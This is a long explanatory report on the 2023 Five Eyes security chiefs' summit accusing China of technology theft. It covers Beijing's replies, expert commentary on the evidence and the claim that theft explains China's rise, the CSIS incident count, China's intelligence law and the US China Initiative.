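# Reactions to the 2023 Five Eyes summit in Palo Alto: China's reply, expert commentary and the later debate on AI theft

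## What the five security chiefs said in October 2023

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War and still centers on signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and, more recently, much of the members' hacking abroad. Each member also has a separate service that counters foreign spying at home. In October 2023 the heads of these five security services appeared together in public for the first time, at Stanford University in California, and accused the Chinese government of stealing technology from companies and universities on an unprecedented scale.

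Christopher Wray, who had invited the others, led the FBI, which is both a police force and the American counter-espionage service. The other four were Ken McCallum of Britain's MI5, Mike Burgess of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), David Vigneault of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and Andrew Hampton of the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS). *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), later described them as heads of "domestic security and intelligence agencies". Nobody on stage represented the American National Security Agency or Britain's GCHQ, which do most of the electronic spying abroad, although Hampton had run New Zealand's equivalent for seven years. The chiefs knew best the cases their own officers had worked, such as a stranger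 courting an employee online or an investor hiding his backers. Their claims about the size of China's hacking effort probably rested in part on other agencies' work.

### The panel, the broadcast and the "joint statement"

The panel took place on Tuesday 17 October 2023, according to the Hoover Institution's (2023) transcript. Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state who directs Hoover, a policy institute at Stanford, asked the questions. More than 450 people attended, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* (2023). The conversation opened the Emerging Technology and Securing Innovation Security Summit, which the FBI hosted in neighbouring Palo Alto. Captions on group photographs in NZSIS's *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023) and The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage*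 (2023) give the date as 16 October. The photographs may well have been taken that day, since Rice mentioned a dinner with the visitors on the night before the panel.

A press conference and closed meetings with entrepreneurs, investors and executives accompanied the panel. The chiefs also gave a joint interview to the CBS programme "60 Minutes", which aired on Sunday 22 October. Rangappa, in *Note from Asha*, took the choice of a Sunday-night network broadcast as a sign of the highest alarm. The interview went well beyond technology. CBS News' *Global intelligence leaders warn against China's technology theft*, published with the broadcast, includes accusations of election meddling and of violence to silence Chinese dissidents abroad. Wray compared the Chinese state to an East Germany with Silicon Valley's technology.

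Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times, called the chiefs' remarks "a rare joint statement by the allies", though it quotes no written statement, only the chiefs' spoken remarks and a denial from the Chinese embassy in Washington. Three written texts from that week are much more guarded and don't mention China. The FBI's announcement, which survives as a repost in WIFLE's *FBI Hosts Five Eyes Summit to Launch Drive to Secure Innovation* (2023), refers to "threats to innovation" in general. McCallum's written statement blames "other states", and the New Zealand release blames "state actors". The FBI was more direct in the blurb for its podcast *The Emerging Technology and Securing Innovation Security Summit*, which says the chiefs were worried about Chinese economic espionage, meaning the theft of trade secrets or technology to benefit a foreign state.

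The "joint statement" seems to have been the shared appearance itself. All five named China or the Chinese Communist Party that day, though some did so less forcefully than others. Hampton mentioned China as one of several countries in his agency's latest threat assessment. The Five Eyes later issued a joint written warning about China, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) describes as a bulletin about Chinese spies who pose as recruiters.

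What the five did issue jointly in October 2023 was advice to companies. NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, from the branch of MI5 that advises businesses, sets out the principles:

- Know the threats: understand how hostile states might try to get hold of the company's technology.
- Secure your environment: give someone responsibility for security risks and a system for managing them.
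- Secure your products: build security in from the start and look after intellectual assets.
- Secure your partnerships: manage the risks that investors, suppliers and collaborators bring.
- Secure your growth: do the same when entering new markets and hiring.

The principles are not binding. They are sensible advice for a small company guarding against almost any thief, and a reader who didn't know about the panel could not tell which state had prompted them. The fuller guidance behind them was originally a British initiative, and the other four countries adopted a shared version in October 2024.

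### What the accusation was

Burgess began by conceding that all nations spy and seek strategic advantage, and that China's wish to innovate in its own interest was "fine and entirely appropriate". He objected to behaviour that "goes well beyond traditional espionage", which he called "the most sustained, scaled, and sophisticated theft of intellectual property" and acquisition of expertise in human history.

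Without this concession, the charge would be easy to answer, because the Five Eyes states run some of the largest spying operations in the world. Burgess needed to distinguish stealing a government's secrets, which his own side does, from stealing a company's secrets so that a rival company can profit. The United States and China had once agreed on such a distinction. As The Record recalled, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged in 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' advantage. Burgess did not cite the pledge on stage, but Wray came close to doing so on "60 Minutes", where he asked China to abide by "its own commitments not to steal innovation".

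Burgess's sentence links theft to the acquisition of expertise. A stolen design is of limited use to people who do not know how to make it work, and he argued that the harm grows when a state obtains both. ABC7 News reported that he said at the press conference that China steals intellectual property, then uses talent programmes (schemes that recruit researchers working abroad), joint ventures and company purchases to gain the skill to exploit it, sometimes for military ends. Much of that later activity is legal. Burgess said on the panel that the expertise comes through "legitimate, open and free academic exchange" as well as through business deals. Yet the version of his line that Reuters and ABC7 News quoted refers to the theft of "intellectual property and expertise", as if both were stolen. He seems to have used both wordings that day. The shorter one was more widely reported, and it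 is a stronger claim than his explanation supports.

Wray said China's effort was hard to counter because it combined several tools: hacking, professional spies, "non-traditional collectors" (people who are not intelligence officers but gather information for them), insiders recruited in companies and laboratories, and joint ventures or investments that look innocent. Vigneault added the sweeping claim that Chinese legislation forces anyone of Chinese origin, anywhere in the world, to help Beijing's intelligence services, but he did not name the law. When Rice later raised the suspicion that had fallen on Asian Americans, Wray answered that he was accusing the Chinese government, not the Chinese people.

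According to the BBC's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage*, the chiefs argued that decoupling Western economies from China would be unrealistic and damaging. They wanted companies and universities to identify and protect sensitive areas instead.

### The figures, and what the public could check

McCallum said MI5 had seen suspected Chinese agents approach more than 20,000 people in Britain through professional networking sites such as LinkedIn, twice the figure it had given before. Newspapers repeated this number more precisely than any other. The agents usually disguise their approach, and the target may not realise at first what is going on. In CBS News' *More from the "Five Eyes" intelligence chiefs' warning to 60 Minutes*, Burgess described one way an approach can develop. Someone posing as a consultant or conference host invites a businessman to a third country and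 breaks into the computer in his hotel room there. The 20,000 figure counts approaches rather than thefts, and MI5 did not say how many people replied or handed anything over, or how it decided that a given profile belonged to a Chinese agent.

Wray said that China has "a bigger hacking program than that of every other major nation combined". He didn't specify whether he was comparing numbers of hackers, numbers of intrusions or volumes of stolen data, and the answer might differ for each. He may have meant numbers of hackers, because when he repeated the claim in a January 2024 interview carried by WCBE (2024), he went straight on to the size of the FBI's own cyber staff. He also made a separate claim about data, saying on the panel that China had stolen more personal and corporate data than any other nation "by orders of magnitude", and on "60 Minutes" that it had stolen more than all other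 nations together. Both versions may be true, but Wray published nothing that would let an outsider test either.

The FBI's caseload is a firmer number but a less informative one. Wray spoke of about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese government efforts to steal information, and said the bureau had at one point been opening a new one every 12 hours. An investigation means only that the FBI thinks a suspicion is worth pursuing. In 2020 a senior American counter-intelligence official said the FBI had more than 1,000 intellectual property cases linked to China. The two figures may not count the same things, and an increase can reflect more agents working on the subject as well as more theft.

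Individual cases could have been stronger evidence, but the chiefs gave few that anyone could look up. The best is in the CBS article, which describes a Chinese company convicted in court of stealing an American firm's wind-turbine technology. After the theft, the American firm's sales collapsed and it laid off nearly 700 people. This is evidently the case of Sinovel, a partly state-owned turbine maker, and its supplier American Superconductor. The trial record and verdict establish that a company stole the technology, but not Wray's broader allegation that the Chinese government directs such theft as national strategy.

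The other cases are supported only by the agencies' own statements. Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss warns of Chinese intellectual property theft and infiltration* (2023) reported that Burgess described one case at the press conference. Chinese intelligence had recruited a visiting professor, a genuine academic, and paid and sent him to Australia with a list of things to find out. He set his doctoral students research topics that matched the list. Burgess said ASIO removed him from the country before he did any harm, but named neither the professor nor the institution. McCallum told the BBC of more than 20 instances in a year in which Chinese companies had considered or tried gaining access to sensitive British technology while hiding China's full role, often behind complicated company structures. He said MI5 and its allies had also disrupted the purchase of a British technology company with links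 to military supply chains. He gave no names either. Security services have ordinary reasons for withholding names, such as protecting sources and sparing victims embarrassment, but this leaves sceptics with nothing to examine.

Some evidence from outside government fits the chiefs' picture of a large and growing effort. Moon (2023), in *Five Eyes security alliance warn of 'unprecedented' Chinese spying*, cited a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage in the United States since 2000, 69% of which came to light after Xi took office. That share could also be high because investigators and journalists looked harder after 2012, and the count includes no comparison with other countries or earlier periods. Moon also noted that experts are unsure how much Chinese commercial spying costs the United States.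 "Unprecedented in human history" is therefore best taken as Burgess's judgement, since he may be right but gave no way to test the claim.

### AI as a tool for theft and as a target

Rice asked which technologies adversaries most wanted. Wray listed AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, robotics and autonomous systems, and then talked mainly about AI.

Wray spoke mostly about how attackers could use AI. It could find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and improve spear phishing, which is fraudulent email tailored to one recipient. He thought AI was mainly making unskilled criminals competent at the time, but would soon make competent ones far more dangerous. China worried him especially because of the data it already held. A hacker with stolen personnel files and a model that can search them and write fluent English can much more easily write a message that a particular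 engineer will open. Wray said at the press conference that China was "closing the malicious circle" by using what it had stolen to steal more.

The CyberWire's *A stern glance from all Five Eyes* presented this use of AI as the new element in the warning, but Wray had already raised it nine months earlier at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said there that China's AI programme was built on stolen data and intellectual property, and that AI could in turn help China's hackers (Fortune, 2023).

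His other worry was that China would steal AI itself. He spent one sentence on it, saying that America leads the world in the technology, "and so the Chinese are keenly interested in stealing our AI". He gave no example and did not explain what he meant by "our AI", which could refer to several different things worth stealing from an AI company or its suppliers. These include the designs of the specialised chips that run models, though they are of little use to a thief without a factory able to make the chips. They also include the code that trains and runs the models, the data, and know-how, meaning the many small lessons about what works. Engineers carry most of this know-how in their heads and take it with them, often lawfully, when they change jobs.

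There are also the model weights, the numbers a language model learns in training. The model turns text into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies them by the weights and adds the results. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little, over an enormous quantity of text, until the model's predictions are good. Much of the money and computing time spent on a model goes into this training. The finished weights are stored in a file. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it.

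Nobody on the panel mentioned model weights, according to the Hoover transcript. The discussion ended with recruitment, Rice's comparison with the nuclear race and Wray's optimism about partnerships. The five principles do not mention weights either, though a company could reasonably count them among the "intellectual assets" it should protect. In its *Companies Summary* (2024), the short American version of the later guidance, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells firms to work out which assets matter most but does not discuss AI models. American policy on AI and China focused mainly on hardware at the time. Shortly before the chiefs spoke, the US government had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese data centres.

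Three months later, the director of the National Security Agency, the partnership's American signals intelligence agency, spoke about AI models specifically in the January 2024 interview in which Wray repeated his hacking comparison. The director said that American companies made the best AI models and that the country had to protect that advantage. He wanted his agency to tell those companies who would try to steal their intellectual property, and how.

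## How the Chinese government answered

The Chinese embassy in Washington replied first, in a statement from its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, that Reuters included in its report on the panel. In the version the Taipei Times printed, Liu rejected "groundless allegations and smears", asked the accusers to view China's development "objectively and fairly", and said Beijing was committed to protecting intellectual property. He did not address any specific claim.

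Beijing took longer to respond. The recorded reply from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates from Monday 23 October, the day after "60 Minutes" aired, and concerned the television interview rather than the panel. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 19, 2023* (2023) contains no question about the summit, and neither does its transcript for 20 October. A reporter may still have asked on one of those days, since the ministry's English transcripts are not always complete.

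### Mao Ning's answer to CNN

A CNN reporter quoted the chiefs' description of China as the greatest espionage threat democracy has ever faced. The reporter then asked Mao Ning, the spokesperson, whether China was engaged in a global espionage campaign and what she would say to large companies, academics and governments who feared that the Chinese government was a security threat.

According to the ministry's transcript for 23 October, Mao said the accusation had "no factual ground" and was "just smears against China". She called the Five Eyes the world's biggest intelligence organisation and said it habitually spread disinformation about China. She also accused the United States of spying indiscriminately on countries around the world, "not least its allies". She concluded that anyone worried about security should worry about the Five Eyes countries, and advised those countries to give up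 their "Cold-War mentality and ideological bias".

Mao's reply barely answered either question. She rejected the whole accusation, but did not say that China refrains from spying abroad or explain what its intelligence services do. Burgess had conceded that all nations spy, so Mao could have accepted that and denied only the theft of trade secrets. She told worried companies to look elsewhere, but a firm deciding whether to let a Chinese investor see its designs would learn nothing from that about how Beijing treats foreign technology.

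The reporter's wording was broad too, and did not mention trade secrets or AI. The chiefs had also given Beijing little to refute, since nobody can rebut a case about an unnamed professor at an unnamed institution. But "no factual ground" is too sweeping, because the wind-turbine conviction, at least, is in the court record.

The ministry's English transcript also seems to omit a remark by Mao on intellectual property. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported Mao as saying that China "attaches great importance to and is committed to protecting intellectual property rights", and to safeguarding international security. The transcript includes only the part about international security. A Korean report, The Asia Business Daily's *China says it "cannot agree" with Five Eyes' criticism of 'technology theft'*, also includes the remark on intellectual property. Mao probably made the remark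 in Chinese and the ministry's translators left it out, although the Korean newspaper may have relied on a Chinese report.

English versions of her remarks also differ in smaller ways. In May 2023, Insurance Journal's *China Rejects Claim Its Spies Are Penetrating Western Critical Infrastructure* (2023) quoted her calling the United States "the empire of hacking", while the official version has "champion of hacking". The October omission matters more because, without the missing remark, the English answer doesn't mention intellectual property.

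### What state media added

The Global Times report mostly repeated Mao's remarks. One sentence about the summit closely follows Reuters, but with "a rare move of collusion" in place of the allies' "rare joint statement".

China Daily, the government's English-language newspaper, ran a commentary three days later that went further. Li (2023), in *Five Eyes blind to own deeds, blame others*, argued that Western governments see themselves as "masters of democracy and development" and so assume that a country which industrialised later must have stolen its achievements. In his view, this sincere belief drives them to contain China and cut it off from the world economy.

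Part of this is reasonable. China trains large numbers of engineers and spends heavily on research, so a good Chinese product is not in itself evidence of theft. But the chiefs did not argue that it was. On the panel, Burgess called China's wish to innovate entirely appropriate, and the wind-turbine case depended on what one company took from another. The chiefs had also rejected the economic separation that Li accused their governments of seeking, though American limits on chip exports give more support to his complaint about containment.

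### Spying for the state and spying for companies

The part of the countercharge about allies is well founded. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked a large collection of its documents, and reports followed that the agency had targeted the phone of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor. The White House said that it was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but it did not say whether it had in the past. In January 2014 Barack Obama promised to stop monitoring the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose.

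Chinese state media have also cited British examples. A 2026 Chinese-language article in Global Times described documents about British spying on delegates to an international conference under Gordon Brown's government. British agents set up fake Wi-Fi networks and hacked delegates' phones, while 45 analysts recorded around the clock who was calling whom. A Turkish minister was among the targets.

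Mao's claim about size is harder to check because China does not publish figures that would allow a comparison. *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (Vucetic and Ben Jaffel, 2026) describes a partnership in which national agencies pool much of their work, with the American ones dominant. Unlike China's Ministry of State Security, it isn't a single organisation. Together, though, the agencies may well be the largest intelligence effort in the world.

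So the charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, at least against anyone who objects to all spying. It doesn't show whether Chinese agents steal trade secrets, because each side could be doing what the other accuses it of. But it does give outsiders a reason to want evidence from the Five Eyes agencies rather than take their word, since deception is part of the agencies' work. Most of these examples also involve governments listening to other governments, the kind of spying Burgess had already conceded.

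Whether that line is fair is a separate dispute. Its clearest statement is the commitment Obama and Xi made in September 2015, under which the purpose of a theft matters as much as the act. The rule treats hacking a manufacturer to learn how a fighter aircraft works as ordinary espionage, but prohibits doing so to help a rival sell a cheaper airliner.

The commitment is also narrower than the chiefs' accusation because it covers only hacking. Much of what the chiefs described in 2023 involved recruited engineers, visiting professors with lists of technology to obtain, and investors who hid their backers.

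The purpose of spying is often hard to establish, because quantum sensors, advanced chips and AI have both military and commercial uses, and a state-owned company may serve both. The rule also suits the United States. Its companies were ahead in many of the fields concerned and had less to gain from stolen designs, while its intelligence agencies could still collect economic information for the government's own use. The Five Eyes countries have not always kept clearly within the rule themselves. A former Australian intelligence officer alleged that Australia bugged Timor-Leste's government offices in 2004, during talks over undersea oil and gas in which an Australian energy company had a large stake. Neither Mao nor Li mentioned this case, which would have been much more awkward for Burgess than that of Merkel's phone.

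China's record since 2015 is mixed. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun in 2014, before the commitment. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies, and Britain said the campaign went against a similar promise China made to it. According to the transcript, Mao did not mention the commitment in October 2023, even though Wray had asked Beijing on "60 Minutes" to honour its promises.

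### A familiar reply

Much of Mao's answer was standard wording. Three days earlier, when a reporter asked about an American estimate that China had more than 500 nuclear warheads, she had also urged Washington to abandon its "Cold War mentality" and view China objectively. She used the word "smears" again in 2026 when she rejected an American accusation about copying the abilities of AI models, as reported in The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

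China also often attacks the Five Eyes itself. *China Policy and the Five Eyes*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a "bruising" state-media campaign to discredit the partnership. The ministry's replies over the years differ mainly in how harsh they are and whether they contain anything specific.

Mao's reply in 2023 was restrained compared with earlier remarks by the ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian. The closest precedent dates from July 2022, when Wray and McCallum warned business leaders in London about Chinese theft of technology. According to the ministry's transcript for 7 July 2022, Zhao responded with a short history of American wars, called the United States the biggest threat to world peace and described MI5 and MI6 as "experts on planting spies". When a reporter asked specifically about the MI5 head's allegations, Zhao dismissed the cases as "pure shadow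 chasing" and compared the accusers to a thief crying "stop thief". The Chinese embassy in London used the same phrase about shadows in a statement quoted by HKFP, a Hong Kong news site, so the two offices were probably working from a common text. Zhao had been blunter still in November 2020, after the five governments criticised Beijing over Hong Kong. *Beijing urges Five Eyes to stop meddling in HK affairs* (Mo, 2020) reported his warning that they would "get their eyes poked and blinded" if they harmed China's interests.

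The reply of May 2023 was more specific. The Five Eyes cyber agencies and Microsoft had published reports about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they linked to China and accused of breaking into American infrastructure. According to the ministry's transcript for 25 May, Mao called the work "extremely unprofessional" and said its chain of evidence was broken, but she did not say where. She also cited an alleged National Security Agency attack on Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, which Chinese institutions had described in a September 2022 report. Still, both sides had put forward documents that outside specialists could examine, and neither did so in October.

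On 1 February 2024 Wang Wenbin, another spokesperson, replied to Wray's claims about Chinese hacking. According to the ministry's transcript, he said that the Americans had no valid evidence and that China opposes all cyberattacks and cracks down on them under its law. Mao's October answer had not included a statement of China's own policy. A week later, Wang responded to another warning from the agencies about Volt Typhoon by calling the Five Eyes the largest intelligence agency in the world and the United States its "No.1 'hacking state'", according to Global Times' *Five Eyes alliance smears China for hacking to cover up for itself* (2024).

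By June 2026 the ministry had shortened its reply to two sentences. The five security services had just issued the joint notice about Chinese spies posing as recruiters, which they called unprecedented, according to Bloomberg's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026). Mao said the Five Eyes had long carried out espionage all over the world, and that it was "ironic" for such an organisation to accuse China. The ministry's transcript for 4 June 2026 contains no denial of the recruiting. Another reporter received much the same answer the next day, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The embassy in London did deny the allegation, calling it "entirely fabricated", and repeated the thief comparison from 2022, as reported in Global Times' *Chinese embassy spokesperson strongly condemns UK intelligence agency* (2026).

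Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, offered a fuller argument that week. He said that intelligence services use an external "threat" to protect their special status and gain influence in domestic politics (quoted in Guo (2026), *中方：“五眼联盟”炒作“中国间谍”很讽刺，纯属无中生有、恶意诽谤*). Security services everywhere, including China's, have that incentive. This is a reason to examine their warnings carefully, but a warning that benefits a service can still be true.

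### The same week's diplomacy

Relations between the governments were improving while the spy chiefs and spokespeople traded accusations. Shortly before CNN's questions on 23 October, Mao welcomed a forthcoming visit by Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, and spoke of a "sound and stable" relationship. Albanese's security chief had made the summit's most sweeping accusation six days earlier. Albanese visited in November, the first Australian prime minister to do so in seven years, according to the ministry's transcript for 8 November 2023. Two days after the panel in California, Mao had also welcomed a visit by the state's governor.

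The day after Mao's answer, the ministry announced that Wang Yi, the foreign minister, would visit the United States from 26 to 28 October, according to its transcript for 24 October. Xi met President Biden in California in November. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's bulletin *U.S. DISABLES PRC CYBER THREAT*, Xi told Biden there that China would not interfere in the 2024 presidential election. The chiefs had accused China of election meddling, among other things, on "60 Minutes", and the ministry had not publicly given the assurance that Xi gave Biden in private.

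Beijing may have kept its October reply mild to protect the coming meeting, though the ministry did not give that reason. The events of 2022 make this explanation less convincing, because Zhao's much harsher reply that year came two days before a meeting with the US secretary of state, as Associated Press' *China lashes out at U.S., British intelligence services* (2022) pointed out.

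## What analysts accepted, disputed and feared for open research

Several Western analysts accepted the chiefs' account of Chinese theft and argued mainly about the remedy. In RUSI's *Clear Five-Eyed Focus Needed on Communist Espionage and Subterfuge*, Andrew Borene, who has worked in intelligence and cyber security for 25 years, called for closer counterintelligence cooperation between the five governments. He also wanted stronger defences in companies and parliaments, such as programmes to spot disloyal insiders and deeper checks before a merger or takeover.

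Borene's more unusual concern was data. In his view, China gathers enormous datasets by theft, purchase and web scraping, often before anyone has decided how to use them. Its agencies could later search them for people to recruit, or use them to train AI. Borene wrote that Western agencies cannot map what China has taken, and that privacy law stops them from combining some kinds of data as China does. He asked for a careful look at how to balance civil liberties against security, but did not propose any specific rule change. The balance would be hard to strike, because an agency that rebuilt China's collection to study it would hold the same private details about its own citizens.

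Borene also pointed to the arrest of two British men suspected of spying for China around Parliament. He thought the allegations would mark an escalation if a court upheld them, but prosecutors dropped the charges in September 2025, before the trial began.

A commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, accepted the chiefs' claims just as readily. *What can Australia do to stem the rise of industrialised intellectual property*, published in The Strategist, called their announcement unsurprising and added that Russia, North Korea, Vietnam, India and Egypt spy too. It argued that Australian universities needed a much stronger security culture, especially since the country was about to receive submarine secrets from the United States and Britain under the AUKUS defence pact. It also called for intelligence agencies and university researchers to work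 together more closely.

Its last proposal was about money. In 2020, universities themselves funded more than half of a $13 billion research budget, and government sources supplied only 15%. A university short of research money has a reason not to question a generous foreign partner too closely. The chiefs offered universities little besides security advice, which won't fix the problem alone if that incentive is part of it.

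### How much of China's rise theft explains

The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, discussed the charge of theft in *The smarter way to exploit China's technical expertise*, first published in the Financial Review in 2024. It agreed with Burgess that the Chinese state had sanctioned large-scale theft, which it called a shortcut to catching up. But it argued that his statement gave an incomplete picture, because headlines about theft assume that the West still has most of the best technology.

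China also pushed multinationals to transfer technology to joint ventures there, and Chinese companies gradually learned to match the multinationals. China trained engineers, paid for research and became exceptionally good at turning know-how into mass production. German carmakers are now expanding in China to learn how to make better electric cars. The article suggested that Australia could copy the method, for example by requiring Chinese minerals companies to form joint ventures in Australia and learning from them. It made an exception for military and dual-use technology, where it expected Australia to keep to American controls.

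This is a milder and better supported version of Li's complaint in China Daily that the West cannot believe China achieved anything by itself. It is also compatible with Burgess's statement on the panel that the greatest harm comes from combining stolen designs with acquired expertise. The two are hard to separate afterwards, because a company might steal a design, earn enough from it to hire good engineers, and then make the next product honestly.

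The article's main figure, that China is ahead in 37 of 44 technologies, comes from ASPI (2023), which claimed only a lead in "high-impact research". According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker finds China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies* (2023), ASPI analysed the most-cited 10% of papers in each field from 2018 to 2022. China therefore ranks first in a field when it produces the most of these highly cited papers.

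A country can lead in research without having the best products. ASPI ranked China first in research on advanced aircraft engines, for example, but China's new airliner, the C919, flew on engines from a French-American company. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, which presents the 2026 update, states that the ranking measures research effort, not a country's current technological level. On that measure, China now leads in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 a year earlier. Its three new leads include natural language processing, the field that language models come from.

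The ranking still supports the Lowy Institute on one point, that China evidently has many capable researchers of its own. Other scientists won't cite a paper much unless it contains something new, and a copied trade secret is a poor basis for such a paper. But the ranking can't show how any particular Chinese company got its designs.

### What the count of incidents shows

The best-known evidence that theft has grown is the count of 224 incidents that Moon cited. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compiled the list from publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States. It runs from 2000 to February 2023, eight months before the summit, and ends with the Chinese balloon that the US military shot down.

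CSIS counts Xi's time in office from November 2012, when he became head of the Central Military Commission. The 69% of incidents reported since then amount to about 155 in a little over ten years, or 15 a year. The other 69 or so date from the nearly thirteen years before, or about 5 a year. Reported cases became roughly three times as frequent. The result barely changes if Xi's period begins in March 2013, when he became president.

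Theft may have grown more or less than the number of listed cases, since a case is usually listed because a prosecutor, security company or journalist made it public. CSIS itself warns that the increase could partly reflect greater attention and a US government more willing to name China. From 2018 the Justice Department also had a programme dedicated to Chinese cases.

The way CSIS compiled the list also raises the totals for the later years. It lists a former Broadcom engineer twice, once when prosecutors charged him in 2021 and again when a judge sentenced him in 2022. It includes the 2020 charges against a New York police officer, which prosecutors dropped in January 2023. It also dates a hacking campaign against pipeline companies to 2021, when the US government disclosed it, although the hacking began in 2011.

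Other features make the total too low. The list omits spies who were never detected, and CSIS left out smuggling cases, spying on American companies inside China and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. CSIS thinks the list underestimates the problem overall, which is plausible. But an undercount doesn't establish the trend, since the missing share may have been larger in 2003 than in 2020.

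The list also covers more than the theft from companies that Burgess alleged. Where CSIS could identify the aim, 54% of incidents involved commercial technology, and others involved military technology or information about government agencies and politicians. CSIS believes that commercial motives have become less important under Xi, who redirected spying towards the state's long-term goals and curbed army units that stole technology to sell it. CSIS also says that Chinese cases far outnumber those of any other country, but the list includes only Chinese cases.

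CSIS puts the cost of commercial and technological espionage in the billions of dollars, but says nobody can measure the long-term cost precisely. A few of its entries give a value, such as $50–100 million for trade secrets taken from Ford and more than $100 million for the formulas of certain coatings. These figures often reflect what the technology cost to develop. The owner still has the technology after the theft, so the damage depends on whether the thief can make and sell a competing product.

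### The Chinese government and people of Chinese descent

On the panel, Rice told Wray that some early efforts against Chinese theft had seemed to treat ethnic background as grounds for suspicion. According to the Hoover Institution transcript, Wray replied that the threat was the Chinese government and the Communist Party, and "sure as heck is not Chinese Americans", who he said were often the victims. He described a student at an American university who praised the Tiananmen Square protesters. Within a day, Chinese security officers had visited the student's family in China, and the parents phoned in alarm. Wray did not say whether the early efforts had been a mistake.

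Earlier in the conversation, Vigneault had blurred that distinction by claiming that Chinese law obliges "any person of Chinese origin", wherever they live, to help Beijing's spies. If that were true, the law would bind every Chinese Canadian, and suspicion based on ancestry would make some sense.

He probably meant the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires "any organization or citizen" to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and Article 10 lets them operate at home and abroad. None of the articles mentions ethnic origin. China does not recognise dual nationality, and Chinese citizens who settle abroad and take another citizenship lose their Chinese one. As written, Article 7 may well apply to a Chinese student in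 Toronto, but it does not apply to a Canadian whose grandparents came from Guangdong. Even the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, which Vigneault's own service published, describes a duty of "citizens".

Legal specialists disagree about how much the law demands even of citizens. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, read it as a shift from defence to offence, because earlier laws mostly required people to help stop foreign spies and this one requires them to help China's own. He noted that it leaves "intelligence" undefined, punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work without explaining how that differs from declining to help, and gives nobody an explicit right to refuse. He too thought that, among individuals, the duty to assist appeared limited to Chinese citizens. But it may also apply to foreign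 organisations, and officers' powers to question people and take over equipment are not restricted to citizens.

Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work under the law has to be defensive. In 2024 Jeremy Daum, who writes for the site China Law Translate, also doubted that the article was meant to make people gather information. He pointed out that it has no penalty of its own, and that under Article 11 agencies are to collect information about foreign-backed threats to China's security. But he thought people would find a direct request from the security services hard to resist, regardless of the statute's wording.

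Chinese officers can pressure anyone with relatives in China, as in Wray's story about the student, and they don't need a new law to do it. Vigneault's concern about coercion was reasonable, but his description of the law was wrong and cast doubt on a whole ethnic group. He may have been speaking loosely, and later in the discussion he endorsed the others' remarks about not stigmatising anyone.

CSIS considers nationality, but not ethnicity, a predictor of espionage. It says Chinese nationals are easier to coerce because they often plan to return to China or have close family there, while Americans of Chinese descent are "very unlikely to be recruited".

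Nationality is still a weak guide for AI companies vetting individual staff. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, calculated the yearly chance that someone in the United States would commit an espionage-related crime and be found out. Between 1990 and 2019, it was about 1 in 2.2 million for people born abroad and 1 in 13.1 million for people born in the country. At the higher rate, an employer with 1,000 foreign-born staff would expect to discover one spy every 2,200 years. A laboratory with valuable secrets surely attracts more spies than an average workplace, and some are never caught. But even a rate a hundred times higher would mean one case a year for every 22,000 foreign-born staff.

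### The China Initiative and its effect on scientists

The early efforts Rice had in mind were probably those of the China Initiative, the Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that began in 2018. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), published in PNAS in 2023, reports that the programme mostly pursued academic scientists of Chinese origin over "research integrity". They were usually accused of not declaring ties to Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants, which can be an offence but is not theft. The programme openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. One of those charged was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

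The department ended the programme in February 2022. Announcing the decision in the speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), the head of its National Security Division said he believed that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under China's name had fed a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to the country. His division would now supervise academic cases, weigh the evidence of intent and the link to national security, and consider civil penalties instead of prosecution. Scientists who voluntarily corrected a past omission would be less likely to face charges.

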